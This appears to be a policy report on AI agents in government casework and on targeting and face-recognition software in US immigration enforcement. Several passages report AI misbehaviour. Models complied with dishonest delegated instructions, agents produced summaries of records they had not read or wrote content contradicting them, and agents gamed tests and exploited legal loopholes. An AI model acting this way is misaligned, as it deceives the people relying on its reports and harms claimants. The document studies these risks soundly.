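Researchers often describe an agent's ability by its time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%, measured by how long they take a skilled human. This is useful for tracking progress, but even an 80% success rate would be a serious problem in a benefits office, where it would mean getting one claim in five wrong. Standard tests may also have little to do with public administration. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) analysed 1,304 papers on tests for agents and concluded that the tests do not meet the public sector's requirements. It also warns of a gap of unknown size between test scores and performance in actual use.

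Afane and colleagues tested AI on something closer to real casework. Colorado's labour department gave them the materials it uses to train staff who decide unemployment claims. They used these to write claims that were clearly eligible, clearly ineligible, or impossible to decide without another fact. They then gave four leading AI platforms the claims, along with the relevant law and official guidance. When a fact was missing, the correct answer was that the claim could not yet be decided, and the platforms gave that answer only 15% of the time on average. When they got it wrong, they usually announced a decision.

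In one of the claims, a worker quits after a permanent pay cut from $35 to $25 an hour. Legally, the cut must have been unreasonable, and the worker must have objected to it and not accepted the new terms. The claim mentions no objection, so before deciding, a careful official would ask whether the worker had objected.

Stronger instructions to hold back made the models withhold decisions even in clear cases. Making the system work through a checklist gave better results. It lists the legal requirements, checks each against the facts in the file, and decides only if the facts support them all. Otherwise, it names what is missing. This raised overall accuracy to 89%, largely by restoring the old decision trees' ability to stop when information was missing. The system still made errors, even though the test cases were short, constructed and much tidier than Daniel's file would be.

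Models have also struggled with real case files. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) tested them on families' service plans and caseworkers' notes from a large Canadian child welfare agency. The models could follow broad themes through a case but could not reliably tell which notes were relevant to the family's goals, especially in complex cases, where caseworkers rely on professional judgment.

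An agent also has to work out what needs doing, because managers often give vague instructions. *Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026) gave ten language models invented records from four public services, including a city budget and a hospital's staffing plan. The records contained problems that an employee should have noticed, such as overdue reviews and missing data. With open-ended instructions, the agents read the records in 97% of runs but produced a document or set themselves a task in only 19%. When told to summarize the records, they usually produced a summary, but in half of those runs they had not read the records.

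Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much more active than the other models. When told to look at the files and see what needed doing, it worked on one of the problems in 87% of runs, but it also wrote something that contradicted the records in 35% of runs. No other model did so under that instruction. An agency that judged agents by how much work they finished would have picked the one that made these errors. The models were older or smaller than the best available when the paper appeared in November 2026, so current agents may do better. The test was also artificial because no colleague ever answered a question.

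States have so far been more cautious in using these tools on actual claims. Afane and colleagues report that Colorado has tried tools that help staff decide unemployment claims, and that New Hampshire is testing an assistant that gathers more complete information when people first apply. Gathering information is a sensible place to start, because missing facts delay many claims and asking an unnecessary question does less harm than wrongly refusing a claim.

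### What a small error rate means for half a million inspections

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates US trucking and bus companies, handles about 500,000 inspections a year, according to FedScoop's *DOT considers taking humans out of the AI loop*. If an agent handled 99% of them correctly, it would still get about 5,000 wrong each year.

Errors accumulate over the steps of an inspection or a grant payment. Suppose an inspection has ten steps, including identifying the company, requesting its records, reading them and comparing them with the rules. If the agent completes each step correctly 99% of the time, it has about a 90.4% chance (0.99¹⁰) of completing all ten without an error.

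| Reliability of each step | Inspections without a fault | Inspections with at least one fault, out of 500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 34.9% | About 326,000 |
| 99% | 90.4% | About 48,000 |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | About 5,000 |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | About 500 |

The agent therefore needs to be about 99.9% reliable at every step to get the overall error rate down to 1%. This calculation assumes that errors occur independently and nothing corrects them. In practice, a later step may catch an earlier error, and some errors do not affect the result. But an agent that misreads one common type of document may make the same mistake about every company that uses that type.

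Ankur Saini, the chief product and technology officer for several units of the Transportation Department, thinks agencies will have to stop requiring human approval for the most ambitious uses of AI. "Otherwise your human will always be your limiting factor," he said. The number of reviewers an agency would need depends on how long they spend on each case. Checking 500,000 inspections for ten minutes each would take about 83,000 hours, or roughly 46 full-time employees working 1,800 hours a year. Spending an hour on each would take about 280 employees. Ten minutes might be enough to check one disputed fact but not to review a company's whole file.

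The agency believes that human inspectors miss many fraudulent companies, so an agent that makes some mistakes could still improve safety by reaching more of them. A wrong order to stop operating could ruin a small haulage firm, while an unnecessary request for documents wastes an afternoon. Saini suggests starting with document requests and other low-risk tasks, which would avoid the worst mistakes.

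### The United Arab Emirates' plan for half of government

The United Arab Emirates has the most far-reaching plans. In April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of government sectors and services would move to AI agents within two years, for "autonomous execution and decision-making". According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, he said AI could now carry out a series of actions without human intervention. The government will judge ministers partly by how quickly they adopt the new standards.

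Much of the work since then has been preparation. In May the cabinet approved a first list of services and a plan to train 80,000 federal employees, according to Zawya's *UAE to use Agentic AI in 50% of government operations*. On 25 November the cabinet approved a strategy and FedAI, a shared platform for building agents, according to the state news agency WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). The strategy's goal is to cut the time that government operations take by at least half. Two days later the government named the platform's first 17 partners, according to Gokulan (2026), in *UAE's next AI leap*.

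The public will mainly see Mira, an assistant that will let people request services in their own words from March 2027. It will first cover work permits, passports, health care and education, according to The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026). The cabinet also has 32 new AI assistants that assess policies and make recommendations to ministers, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026). Ministers still make the decisions.

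Emirates 24|7's *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* names three systems that already perform tasks: Abu Dhabi's TAMM AutoGov, Dubai's RTA Mahboub and a licence renewal service in Ajman. It reports that some recurring services no longer require a new request each time. Older software could handle many renewals, since they have a known date and usually fixed conditions, which makes them much easier than deciding whether Daniel had a good reason to miss his examination.

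Whether the UAE meets its 50% target will depend on what it counts. Mohamed Roushdy, the chief information officer of a finance company, says in Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations* that the target is achievable if it includes services in which AI only assists. He expects fully autonomous decisions in complex areas to be harder. Official statements don't settle whether assisted services count. In August an official, Huda Al Hashimi, said "Human leads, AI enables", according to *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026). The November strategy refers to models "supported by" AI agents. The UAE could therefore declare success while officials still decide every difficult case.

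Ramos and Stojmenova Duh call the plan reckless. They argue that each step an agent takes builds on the one before, so by the time anyone notices the harm, nobody can trace its cause. Forethought is more hopeful, because AI systems produce written records as they work, which other AI systems could search for suspicious behaviour. This helps only if agencies keep the records and let outsiders see them. In the humanities grants case, the government's first set of documents did not mention ChatGPT. Forethought proposes that the law require agencies to log their use of AI and treat the logs as federal records.

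### American officials disagree

Rudolf Rojas, a technology official at the US Department of Agriculture, says that keeping a human in the loop is "untenable" because staff cuts have left the department without the resources to do it. He would still give agents as few privileges as possible and monitor them continuously, according to FedScoop's *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*. The department's lack of resources does not show that agents have become reliable enough to work alone. An agency that has lost its reviewers may also lack the staff to monitor agents.

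Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, wants to keep people involved. He compared careless use of AI to giving a child a gun, because the adult remains responsible for what happens. Kevin Walsh of the Government Accountability Office worries that the government does not understand the technology well enough to oversee it. FedScoop reports that Melody Bell of the Energy Department said her organisation would always keep people involved, and that officials from ICE and the FBI have also been hesitant about agents. Jennifer Rostami works at the General Services Administration (GSA), which provides buildings, contracts and technology to other agencies. She argues in FedScoop's *GSA playing catch-up with industry on AI and tech, agency head says* (2026) that government must not introduce systems whose mistakes harm members of the public.

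In April, Washington Technology's *GSA No. 2 talks ‘million hours challenge,’ scaling agency AI efforts* (2026) described GSA's goal of saving a million hours of staff time. By June, its deputy head, Michael Lynch, claimed it had saved about 900,000. He attributed 400,000 to automation and 500,000 to employees who had pointed out work that GSA could drop or simplify, according to Nextgov's *GSA’s AI adoption is driving significant time savings, officials say* (2026). More than half of the savings may therefore have needed no AI. Lynch linked the automation figure to the 70% of employees who regularly use AI, so it mostly concerns tools that help staff with their work. Federal News Network's *After DOGE-era cuts, GSA resumes hiring, scrutinizes in-office attendance for employees* (2026) reports that GSA is also trying to hire hundreds of people after last year's cuts.

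The administration's most visible AI service, America.gov, opened on 29 September 2026. It answers questions using information from roughly 29,000 government websites and tells people where to find a service, according to FedScoop's *Trump launches AI-fueled America.gov in bid to tie government services together*. At launch it could not renew a passport or submit a form. In November, Amy Gleason, who runs the US DOGE Service, said that doing work on users' behalf would come later. She also told an audience that health department employees have only language models in a browser at work, not agents, MeriTalk reports.

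Members of the public can use agents too. After months of trying to recover tax that the District of Columbia had wrongly withheld, Gleason gave the task to her own AI agent. It found that the city was waiting for a utility bill, obtained and uploaded the bill, and telephoned the city to follow up. She did not yet know whether the refund would arrive. A similar agent could help people answer the long forms that HMRC sent to parents, or object within Austria's two-week limit. But an agency needs to know that the agent has permission to act, and a person who shares her login with an agent may give it far more power than she intended.

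### Would an agent refuse an unlawful order?

Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues studied how people delegate dishonest acts to machines in experiments published in Nature in 2025. In one task, participants earned more money if they reported higher die rolls than they had seen. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, but fewer than one in five chose full honesty when they could set a machine a general goal on a scale from accuracy to profit. In other experiments, participants wrote instructions for a person or a language model. Most people refused to carry out fully dishonest instructions, but the models usually complied. Explicit bans on cheating in the specific task made the models comply less often but usually did not stop them.

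A minister who would never tell an official to reject eligible claimants might tell an agent to cut disability spending by a fifth. The agent could then unlawfully reject eligible claimants without anyone having ordered it. The experiments involved small payments and models that predate the paper, so they do not show how often today's government systems would refuse. They may also overstate how often people would refuse at work, because participants did not risk losing their jobs.

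Later tests have not settled the matter. In Kozachek and Srivastava's study, the agents rarely tested the limits of their environment, and their most common failing was leaving work undone. They often stated that they needed an instruction, and they stated in fewer than 1% of open-ended runs that the files should stay as they were, so they were not refusing on principle. Nobody in the study told them to do anything unlawful.

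Developers partly decide whose instructions an agent follows. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes one published set of principles under which a model gives priority first to the platform that deploys it, then to the application's developer, and then to the user. If an agency's leaders controlled the top-priority instructions, those would take priority over an objection typed in by a caseworker. Developers can also build in refusals, but these would apply wherever the same model is used, so a mistaken refusal could delay lawful payments in every office at once.

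In a 2025 article in the Fordham Law Review, Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors argued that developers should design AI agents to refuse illegal actions even when those actions would serve the people giving the orders. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that the idea draws on the law of agency, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf. A human agent must obey the law whatever her employer wants, and the employer should not escape this limit by using a machine instead.

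*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) questions whether agency law can be applied directly to AI agents, since they are software. It suggests using that law as a list of harms for designers to prevent. In practice, someone must also decide which laws an agent has to follow and how certain it must be before it refuses. Forethought considers both questions open. It also mentions a narrower rule that would require government AI to refuse only when asked to help undermine the constitutional order.

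An agent might also obey the letter of the law and defeat its purpose. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes a thought experiment about an AI that knows every law and has the goal of "maximum profit legally". It would probably find loopholes, including some that people would never notice. According to the paper, the threat of sanctions probably could not prevent this, and whether anyone can build an agent that treats the law as a duty is an open question. Testing for this is hard because agents tend to find ways to pass a test without doing what its designers wanted.

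During the 2025 funding freeze, agencies had a single day to work out which payments the law required. An AI agent designed to follow the law might have compared every funding line with its statute that afternoon and refused to stop the required payments. But judges disagreed for more than a year about parts of the freeze. An agent would have had to choose an interpretation on the first day, and if it chose wrongly, it would have repeated the error in every programme.

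### Dates and assumptions

The nearest dates come from officials who are responsible for meeting them, so they are targets as much as forecasts.

| Date | What officials expect | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 or 2027 | America.gov begins to handle transactions | Agencies connect their systems and can confirm who each user is |
| March 2027 | Mira opens to everyone who uses UAE federal services | Federal bodies connect their services on time |
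| June 2027 | GSA's David Shive expects to be "90% of the way there" in equipping staff with AI | Adoption continues at its recent pace; he gave no measure |
| April 2028 | AI agents support or run half of UAE federal services | Ministries redesign their procedures, and assisted services may count |

It is already uncertain when people will be able to renew passports and enrol in Medicare on America.gov. In a fact sheet, the White House promised both services before the end of 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Launches AI-Powered America.gov Platform*, but the government's chief design officer, Joe Gebbia, spoke of 2027 on the day of the launch. The White House budget office has until late December just to tell agencies how to connect to the site.

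These dates depend on more than how quickly AI models improve. Manish Ranjan of the research firm IDC told Computer Weekly that the UAE already has most of the computing power it needs, and that redesigning workflows, policies and processes will be the hardest part and take several years. Even if a better model could read Daniel's medical reports more accurately next year, it could not retrieve his contribution record until the agency holding it connected its database.

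## How far does AI reach into arrests today?

American immigration authorities have already connected many databases that other agencies still keep apart. Software now suggests whom to arrest, where that person may live and who a stranger on the street might be, but officers still have to make the arrest. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) rated 35 law-enforcement uses as high-impact in its 2025 AI inventory.

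| Step | What software does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Gather data | Collects addresses, tips and sightings of number plates | Sign contracts and data agreements |
| Match | Links records that seem to belong to one person | Check doubtful links |
| Score and map | Rates addresses and shows them on a map | Choose a person or an area |
| List | Stores the selected names | A supervisor approves them |
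| Warrant | Can fill in the form | An authorised immigration official issues it |
| Send a team | Shows where targets may be | Officers travel, watch buildings and follow cars |
| Identify | Compares a face or fingerprints with stored records | An officer decides whether to believe the result |
| Arrest | Nothing | Officers stop, restrain and drive away the person |

### From a criminal record to a point on a map

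ICE officers use ELITE, a tool supplied by the data company Palantir, to look for targets. DHS's AI inventory entry, *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, dates ELITE's first use to 7 June 2025. A language model extracts addresses from arrest histories and warrants and puts them in a standard format, so officers don't have to search each document. Another model summarises and sorts tips from the public, according to DHS's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*.

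ELITE also receives addresses from other sources, including the health department, and shows potential targets on a map, according to internal ICE material reported in 404 Media's *‘ELITE’*. When an officer selects someone, the tool displays their photograph, date of birth, last known address and a score from 0 to 100 for how reliable that address is, according to IBTimes UK. Officers can also select several people at once by drawing a shape on the map, according to a summary of the user guide in Particle.news' *Guide and Deposition Link ICE Raids to ELITE Targeting App*.

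DHS decided that ELITE was not high-impact, which exempts it from the White House's minimum safeguards. It argued that the AI only extracts addresses, which officers check before acting. That may be true of the language model, but 404 Media reports that the user guide describes ELITE as a tool for "identifying and prioritizing high-value targets". Filtering people and plotting them on a map doesn't require a language model, so reviewers who look only at the AI can miss the features that most influence where officers go.

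Palantir is also building ImmigrationOS, a broader system for selecting people for removal, managing their cases and tracking departures, under a $30 million contract with ICE (Immigration Policy Tracking Project, *Palantir awarded $30 million to build ImmigrationOS surveillance platform for ICE*). IBTimes UK reports a separate $29.9 million contract for ELITE.

Commercial data can show where a car has been as well as where its owner is registered. In November 2026 ICE was moving to extend its contract for nationwide number-plate data, according to Immigration Analytics' *ICE License Plate Readers* (2026). The paper also describes reports that officers were scanning plates at random despite DHS privacy limits. Cushing's *border patrol* (2026) recounts a finding from 404 Media that Border Patrol has units that analyse people's financial activity and suggest drivers for local police to stop,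 even when nobody suspects the driver of a specific crime.

### How a poor list can still choose a neighbourhood

A lawsuit in Oregon produced the most detailed public account of ELITE in use. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* describes the testimony and the ruling by Judge Mustafa Kasubhai. ELITE plotted people with an "immigration nexus", which could mean any earlier contact with immigration authorities, so it could include people who had come lawfully and later become citizens. Kasubhai highlighted testimony that the leads were generally "not accurate". One officer said the app could give an address a score of 100% and still be wrong.

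Unreliable addresses can still help officers choose where to go. If each address on the map has only a 30% chance of being current, an officer who visits one will probably not find the person. But if ten people on the list have addresses in the same apartment complex, the chance that at least one of them lives there is about 97% (1 − 0.7¹⁰), assuming the errors are independent, though the officers won't know which one.

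In October 2025 the Portland field office sent officers to an apartment complex in Woodburn, Oregon. One officer called the complex "target rich" because several cars there had owners with a criminal or immigration history. Officers picked number plates at random and asked a colleague to look them up. They saw a man get into a white van, found that its registered owner was on a target list, and followed the van without confirming who was driving.

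The officers had no warrant for the farm workers they arrested. Truthout's *Newly Released Footage Highlights ICE's Use of Facial Recognition Technology* describes footage of agents pulling a woman out of the van. Kasubhai wrote that officers had been "casting dragnets" over towns where they believed agricultural workers lived. ELITE informed the choice of location, but the officers chose the van and made the arrests.

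### The face-recognition app

Officers use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to identify people they have stopped. It can photograph a face, fingerprints or an identity document, and sends the images to Customs and Border Protection. DHS's *Mobile Fortify* describes the results as "possible matches". The government databases the app draws on contain more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026).

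One of the people arrested in Woodburn was a woman known in court as M-J-M-A-. An officer photographed her, and ICE's facial recognition app returned a "similar person", but he wasn't sure it was her. A second search returned somebody else. Both names were wrong, according to 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*. ICE moved her to Tacoma, Washington, the same day and released her within a few days, after her lawyers went to court.

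Searching a large database gives the software many chances to find the wrong person. If it compares one face with 100 million photographs and wrongly accepts one in every 50 million pairs of different people, it will return an average of two false matches per search. If the person is not in the database, every match will be false. Fingerprints are more reliable, and Kasubhai noted that nothing short of fingerprinting would have established M-J-M-A-'s identity with certainty.

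ICE has nevertheless called the app's results a "definitive" determination of immigration status, 404 Media reports. Three campaign groups argue that officers could even disregard an American birth certificate if the app indicated the holder was a foreigner, according to Biometric Update's *ICE biometrics underpin broader surveillance network, report argues*. If officers follow that policy, a misidentified citizen has little chance of correcting the mistake on the street.

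Mobile Fortify can also fail to find a match. In the Woodburn footage, an agent says the app "couldn't find" one of the detained workers. The agents had already restrained the workers by then, so the failed search could not have prevented the stop.

Illinois and Chicago have sued DHS over its use of the app. Their complaint alleges that agents stopped two teenagers on bicycles, one of whom said he was 16 and an American citizen but did not have his school ID with him. By the complaint's account, one agent asked another, "Can you do facial?" and the second pointed a phone at the boy's face. The complaint also alleges that agents have used the app more than 100,000 times and that DHS keeps the data for up to 15 years, according to Biometric Update's *ICE’s expanding use of FRT on minors collides with DHS policy*. The number of uses does not show how many scans were wrong.

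Some people face consequences without being arrested. Activists and journalists told NPR that agents had photographed them, called them by name or led them to their own homes (*ICE has spun a massive surveillance web*, 2026). Kimery (2026) writes in *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* that information ICE records about a person can also reach the officers who screen travellers at the border.

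DHS put Mobile Fortify into use before it had finished the safeguards. In February 2026, nine months after the app's launch, DHS had not developed an appropriate fail-safe for the app or for ICE's number-plate tool, MeriTalk reports. The White House budget office had given agencies until 3 April to stop using high-impact systems that did not meet its requirements. DHS published an updated inventory in July with most of the missing safeguards filled in, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). DHS had earlier said that the number-plate tool became operational in September 2025, but the updated inventory lists it as a pilot and no longer includes the section on its safeguards. Pilots of limited size and length are exempt from the minimum requirements.

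### Do better lists produce more arrests?

ICE's arrests rose steeply in 2025, but ELITE probably did not cause the first part of the rise, because arrests were already increasing before it went into use in June. In January, officials told each field office to make 75 arrests a day, which would raise the national total from a few hundred a day to at least 1,200, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE directed to increase arrests to meet daily quotas*. The White House adviser Stephen Miller has since spoken of a target of 3,000 a day.

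ICE has also hired many more officers, so it can make more arrests even with the same list. Agreements with local police and jails add further arrests. When local police book a suspect, DHS automatically receives the fingerprints and can identify the person. ICE can then pick up the person from jail, so officers don't need a confidence score or have to search for a current address. ICE makes many of its arrests this way in states such as Texas and Florida, where jails cooperate widely. Where states limit cooperation, officers have to find more people at home, at work or on the street.

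Agents often raid car parks and workplaces without a list of names. In June 2025, agents at a tow yard near Los Angeles held Jason Brian Gavidia, an American citizen, against a fence and repeatedly asked which hospital he was born in. They had stopped him before they knew who he was, so the stop did not result from a face-recognition error.

Better targeting also seems unlikely to have driven the increase, because the share of people arrested who had no criminal conviction rose in 2025. If ICE had mainly used its new software to find people with serious convictions, that share should have fallen, unless other kinds of arrest grew even faster. The tools may therefore have changed who was arrested in some neighbourhoods without explaining much of the national increase. Public arrest totals cannot settle the question because they do not include whether an officer used ELITE. A better test would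 compare similar field offices before and after they received the tool, accounting for changes in staff and jail transfers.

Even a perfect list would leave ICE short of officers. One officer in the Oregon case testified that his team had a verbal order to aim for eight arrests a day. The team had nine to 12 officers, according to Briefly's *ICE agents reveal daily arrest quotas and surveillance app*, so the target was less than one arrest per officer. At that pace, 3,000 arrests a day would take 375 teams, or roughly 3,400 to 4,500 officers working every day, no matter how many names were in ELITE.

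### Why a speed camera can finish the job

A speed camera can issue a penalty without an officer because the government does not need to find the driver. Dutch speeding fines go to the car's registered owner, whoever was driving.

The officers in Woodburn also knew the van's plate and its registered owner, but not who was inside. Knowing the owner can be enough to issue a fine, but officers making an arrest need to have the right person.

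An outdated address also causes different problems for fines and arrests. The agency can send another letter about a fine at almost no cost, though the driver may miss the deadline to object. Officers making an arrest waste a trip and may stop whoever lives there now.

### What courts have required before a stop or an arrest

An officer normally needs reasonable suspicion to stop someone, which means specific facts suggesting that this person is breaking the law. An immigration arrest without a warrant requires more. The officer must have reason to believe that the person is both in the country unlawfully and likely to escape before an official can issue a warrant.

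In July 2025 Judge Maame Ewusi-Mensah Frimpong in Los Angeles barred agents from stopping people based only on their apparent ethnicity, their use of Spanish or accented English, their location, or their type of work. The Supreme Court suspended her order on 8 September without a majority opinion. In June 2026 the plaintiffs, including Gavidia, used ACLU of Southern California's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction re Warrantless Arrests* (2026) to ask her for a separate order on warrantless arrests.

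A separate order in eastern California requires Border Patrol agents to have reasonable suspicion before they detain someone, and to establish a flight risk before they arrest someone without a warrant. Agents must also submit documentation of these stops and arrests, as the U.S. District Court (2026) there explained in a later ruling on the order. Atkins (2026) reports in *Feds Urge 9th Circ. To Lift Block On Calif. Border Patrol Sweeps* that the government asked an appeals court in April 2026 to lift the order.

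Kasubhai's order in Oregon, issued on 4 February 2026, was narrower. It bars ICE from making warrantless arrests there unless the officer first determines that the particular person is likely to escape. The Daily Astorian's *Federal judge blocks immigration agents from making warrantless arrests in Oregon* (2026) notes that judges had imposed similar rules in Colorado and Washington, DC. The Washington lawsuit covers people arrested since 11 August 2025, and the U.S. District Court there (2026) ruled on enforcement of its order in May 2026.

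The government argued in Oregon that ICE had already solved the problem. Its acting director, Todd Lyons, had told officers in a January memo to assess and document the likelihood of escape for every arrest without a warrant. Kasubhai doubted that officers were following the memo. He ordered the government to report on these arrests every thirty days, including the circumstances of each one, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*. The government appealed in April.

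ICE once used software for a similar judgment. Starting in 2019, its Hurricane Score rated people from one to five on the risk that they would disappear while their cases were pending. FedScoop reports that ICE had retired the tool by July 2026. The tool used information about people ICE was already supervising, so it could not have assessed an unidentified person in a van.

None of these orders forbids ICE from using ELITE. They may even make an accurate list more valuable, because officers who know whom they want to arrest can get an administrative warrant before leaving the office. If the official issuing the warrants approves a long list as quickly as DHS approved terminating 735 students' records, officers will get their warrants with little additional human review of each name.

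## Which steps of detention and deportation still need people?

After an arrest, ICE has to hold the person, get a deportation order, get another country's agreement, and put the person on a plane or bus. In the 2026 fiscal year, which ended on 30 September, it made 474,850 arrests and carried out 483,200 deportations, according to ABC News' *ICE reports record immigration arrests, deportations since Trump White House return* (2026). Deportations can exceed arrests because ICE also deports people the Border Patrol arrested.

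| Step | Who takes part | What software could do | What still needs a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custody | Arresting officers, intake staff | Match fingerprints, open a file, find a free bed | Search, restrain and drive the detainee |
| Detention | Guards, cooks, doctors and nurses | Plan shifts, track medicines and court dates | Guard, feed and treat the detainee |
| Order | ICE lawyer, immigration judge, interpreter | Draft the charges, summarise the file | In most contested cases, the law requires a judge |
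| Travel papers | Deportation officer, consular official | Fill in the application | The other government must agree |
| Transport | Bus crews, pilots, guards, a medic | Book seats, print the passenger list | Move and watch the detainee |
| Arrival | Border officers of the receiving country | Send the passenger list ahead | Let the plane land and the passenger in |

The removal order and travel papers are based on records, and a language model could draft most of the documents. The hearing still legally requires a person, because the law defines an immigration judge as an attorney appointed by the Attorney General. But many deportations never reach a judge. In expedited removal, a fast procedure mainly for recent arrivals, an immigration officer issues the order. When the government ended parole programmes, it made thousands of people immediately eligible for fast-tracked removal, according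 to UCLA Luskin's *Unseen Latino Deportations* (2026). Changing someone's immigration status can therefore remove the judge from their case.

Deportation still depends on the receiving country agreeing to take people. In January 2025, Colombia refused to let two American military planes carrying deportees land. It gave way within a day, after President Trump threatened tariffs. More officers or better software would not have resolved the dispute.

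### More officers, with less training

Congress voted tens of billions of dollars for immigration enforcement in July 2025. ICE had about 21,000 employees when Trump took office and 29,000 in July 2026, according to *ICE Plans 5,000 New Hires to Help With Deportation Drive* (Berzon and Aleaziz, 2026). These totals include investigators, lawyers and office staff.

Homeland Security's figure of 12,000 new officers and agents covers both deportation officers and criminal investigators, according to Associated Press' *Maine shooting and officer’s background raise new questions about ICE’s rapid hiring* (2026). The figure counts everyone hired, including any who have since left. RedState's *Promises Kept* (2026), a commentary that supports the deportation campaign, says more than 3,000 employees left in the first half of 2026. Many were recruits who quit or lost their jobs soon after joining,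 according to a Washington Examiner analysis described in Raw Story's *ICE bleeding staff at record rate as firings and resignations soar* (2026).

ICE reached its hiring targets partly by shortening training. By late 2025, new deportation officers without police experience received 297 hours of instruction, down from 543, according to an inspector general's report described in Scripps News' *Trump's ICE hiring surge came with cuts to officer training, watchdog finds* (2026). Recruits with police experience took an online course instead of spending 29 days in a classroom, and five of them finished it in under two hours.

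Berzon and Aleaziz report that nearly 7,500 people were still waiting for full background checks in September 2026 and could work only on a limited basis. Contractors help with the checks, but federal employees must review the results and decide who stays. Agents were under pressure to work seven days a week, and ICE planned to hire 5,000 more people by the end of the year.

ICE's deportations rose faster than its staff, and deportations per employee went from about 13 in 2024 to about 17 in 2026. The staff figures exclude contractors' guards, local police and agents on loan from other agencies, so the increase doesn't show that technology made officers more productive.

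### Guards, nurses and beds

ICE held fewer than 40,000 people in January 2025 and a record of about 73,000 a year later, according to CBS News' *ICE's detainee population reaches new record high of 73,000, as crackdown widens* (2026). By July 2026 the daily average was about 66,000. The number of detention sites had risen from 134 to 272, according to Migration Policy Institute's *ICE’s Fast-Growing Detention Network Faces Scrutiny amid Record Deaths and Alleged Waste* (2026). Davis Vanguard's *Vera Institute Report Documents Unprecedented ICE Detention Growth* (2026) reports that the Vera Institute of Justice, a nonprofit that studies prisons, counted 456 sites in spring 2026, more than twice as many as ICE then acknowledged.

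The government wants room for 100,000 detainees. The American Immigration Council, which advocates for immigrants, estimated that the new funding could pay for over 130,000 places, according to Hindustan Times' *How many detainees are currently in ICE custody?* (2026). But ICE has abandoned many of its plans to convert warehouses into detention centres, and several of those plans met local opposition.

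Each detention site also needs staff around the clock. A week has 168 hours, so one guard post takes 4.2 employees working 40 hours each, not counting cover for holidays and sick leave. The ratio of guards to detainees varies by site, but if there were one guard on duty for every 20 detainees, 66,000 detainees would need 3,300 guards at any moment and almost 14,000 on the payroll.

Medical care is hard to expand at the same speed. Thirty-seven people died in ICE custody in the 2026 fiscal year, the most in the agency's history. *This Week by the {Immigration} Numbers (November 9, 2026)* (Kocher, 2026) reports that ICE's investigators reviewed 29 earlier deaths and found deficient medical care in 23. In at least eight cases, medical staff performed CPR incorrectly or not at all. Software could have flagged a missed dose or an abnormal test result, but someone would still have had to go to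 the cell to treat the patient.

Private companies run many of the detention centres. Their guards are not officials, but they can refuse an order, quit, or testify about what they saw. Federal law protects contractors' employees who report lawbreaking to Congress or an inspector general. The company can usually dismiss a guard more easily than an agency can dismiss a permanent civil servant, so one refusal may change little. Several refusals at once would be harder to handle. DOGE staff could type the humanities chairman's name under letters he had not written, but a detention centre needs guards who are physically present on each shift.

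### From a shortage of beds to a shortage of orders

In 2025 beds were probably the tightest limit. "You can't do mass deportation unless you have beds," Todd Bensman, a former adviser to the White House border chief, told Axios, in *How Trump's "self-deportation" push has ramped up* (2026). How many people a given number of beds can serve depends on how long each person stays:

Departures per year = beds ÷ average stay in days × 365

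Axios reports that detainees who agree to leave through a government programme spend an average of 17 days in detention, compared with a typical 50.

| Average stay | 40,000 beds | 66,000 beds | 100,000 beds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 days | 292,000 | 482,000 | 730,000 |
| 17 days | 859,000 | 1.42 million | 2.15 million |

If detainees stayed 50 days, even 100,000 beds would not be enough to meet the government's goal of a million deportations a year. With 17-day stays, ICE could meet that goal with fewer beds than it needed for the 66,000 people it held in July. This assumes that every bed is full and every detainee leaves the country, so the actual number of deportations would be lower. ICE also can't cut every stay to 17 days, because people who fight their cases are held longer than people who have agreed to leave.

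By mid-2026, ICE was holding fewer people than in January even though arrests had risen to more than 50,000 a month, which suggests that a shortage of beds was no longer the main problem. Formal removals, which bar a person from returning for years, did not rise with arrests. TRAC, a research group that obtains immigration records through lawsuits, counted 26,908 formal removals in July and found that they had largely levelled off during the year (*Immigration Removals Fall During the Second Trump Administration*, 2026).

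In late 2026, the immigration courts are therefore probably the tightest limit on deporting people who contest their removal, followed by the countries that have to take them back. The Los Angeles Times article *Deportations climb under Trump but fall short of White House target* (2026) names the same two obstacles. Migrants used to come mostly from Mexico and rarely sought asylum, but they now come from many countries, some of which are harder to return them to. The courts had about 3.7 million pending cases at the start of 2025 and 3.4 million that autumn, or more than 5,600 for each of the roughly 600 judges. The same law that paid for officers and beds caps the number of immigration judges at 800 from November 2028.

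Other parts of government have filled some of the staffing gaps. The number of agreements that let local police do immigration work grew from 135 in January 2025 to more than 1,000 by that September. Military crews flew some deportees in early 2025, and the Pentagon later approved up to 600 military lawyers to serve as temporary immigration judges. Extra staff can't, however, make a receiving country such as Colombia accept a deportation flight.

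### Getting detainees to give up their cases

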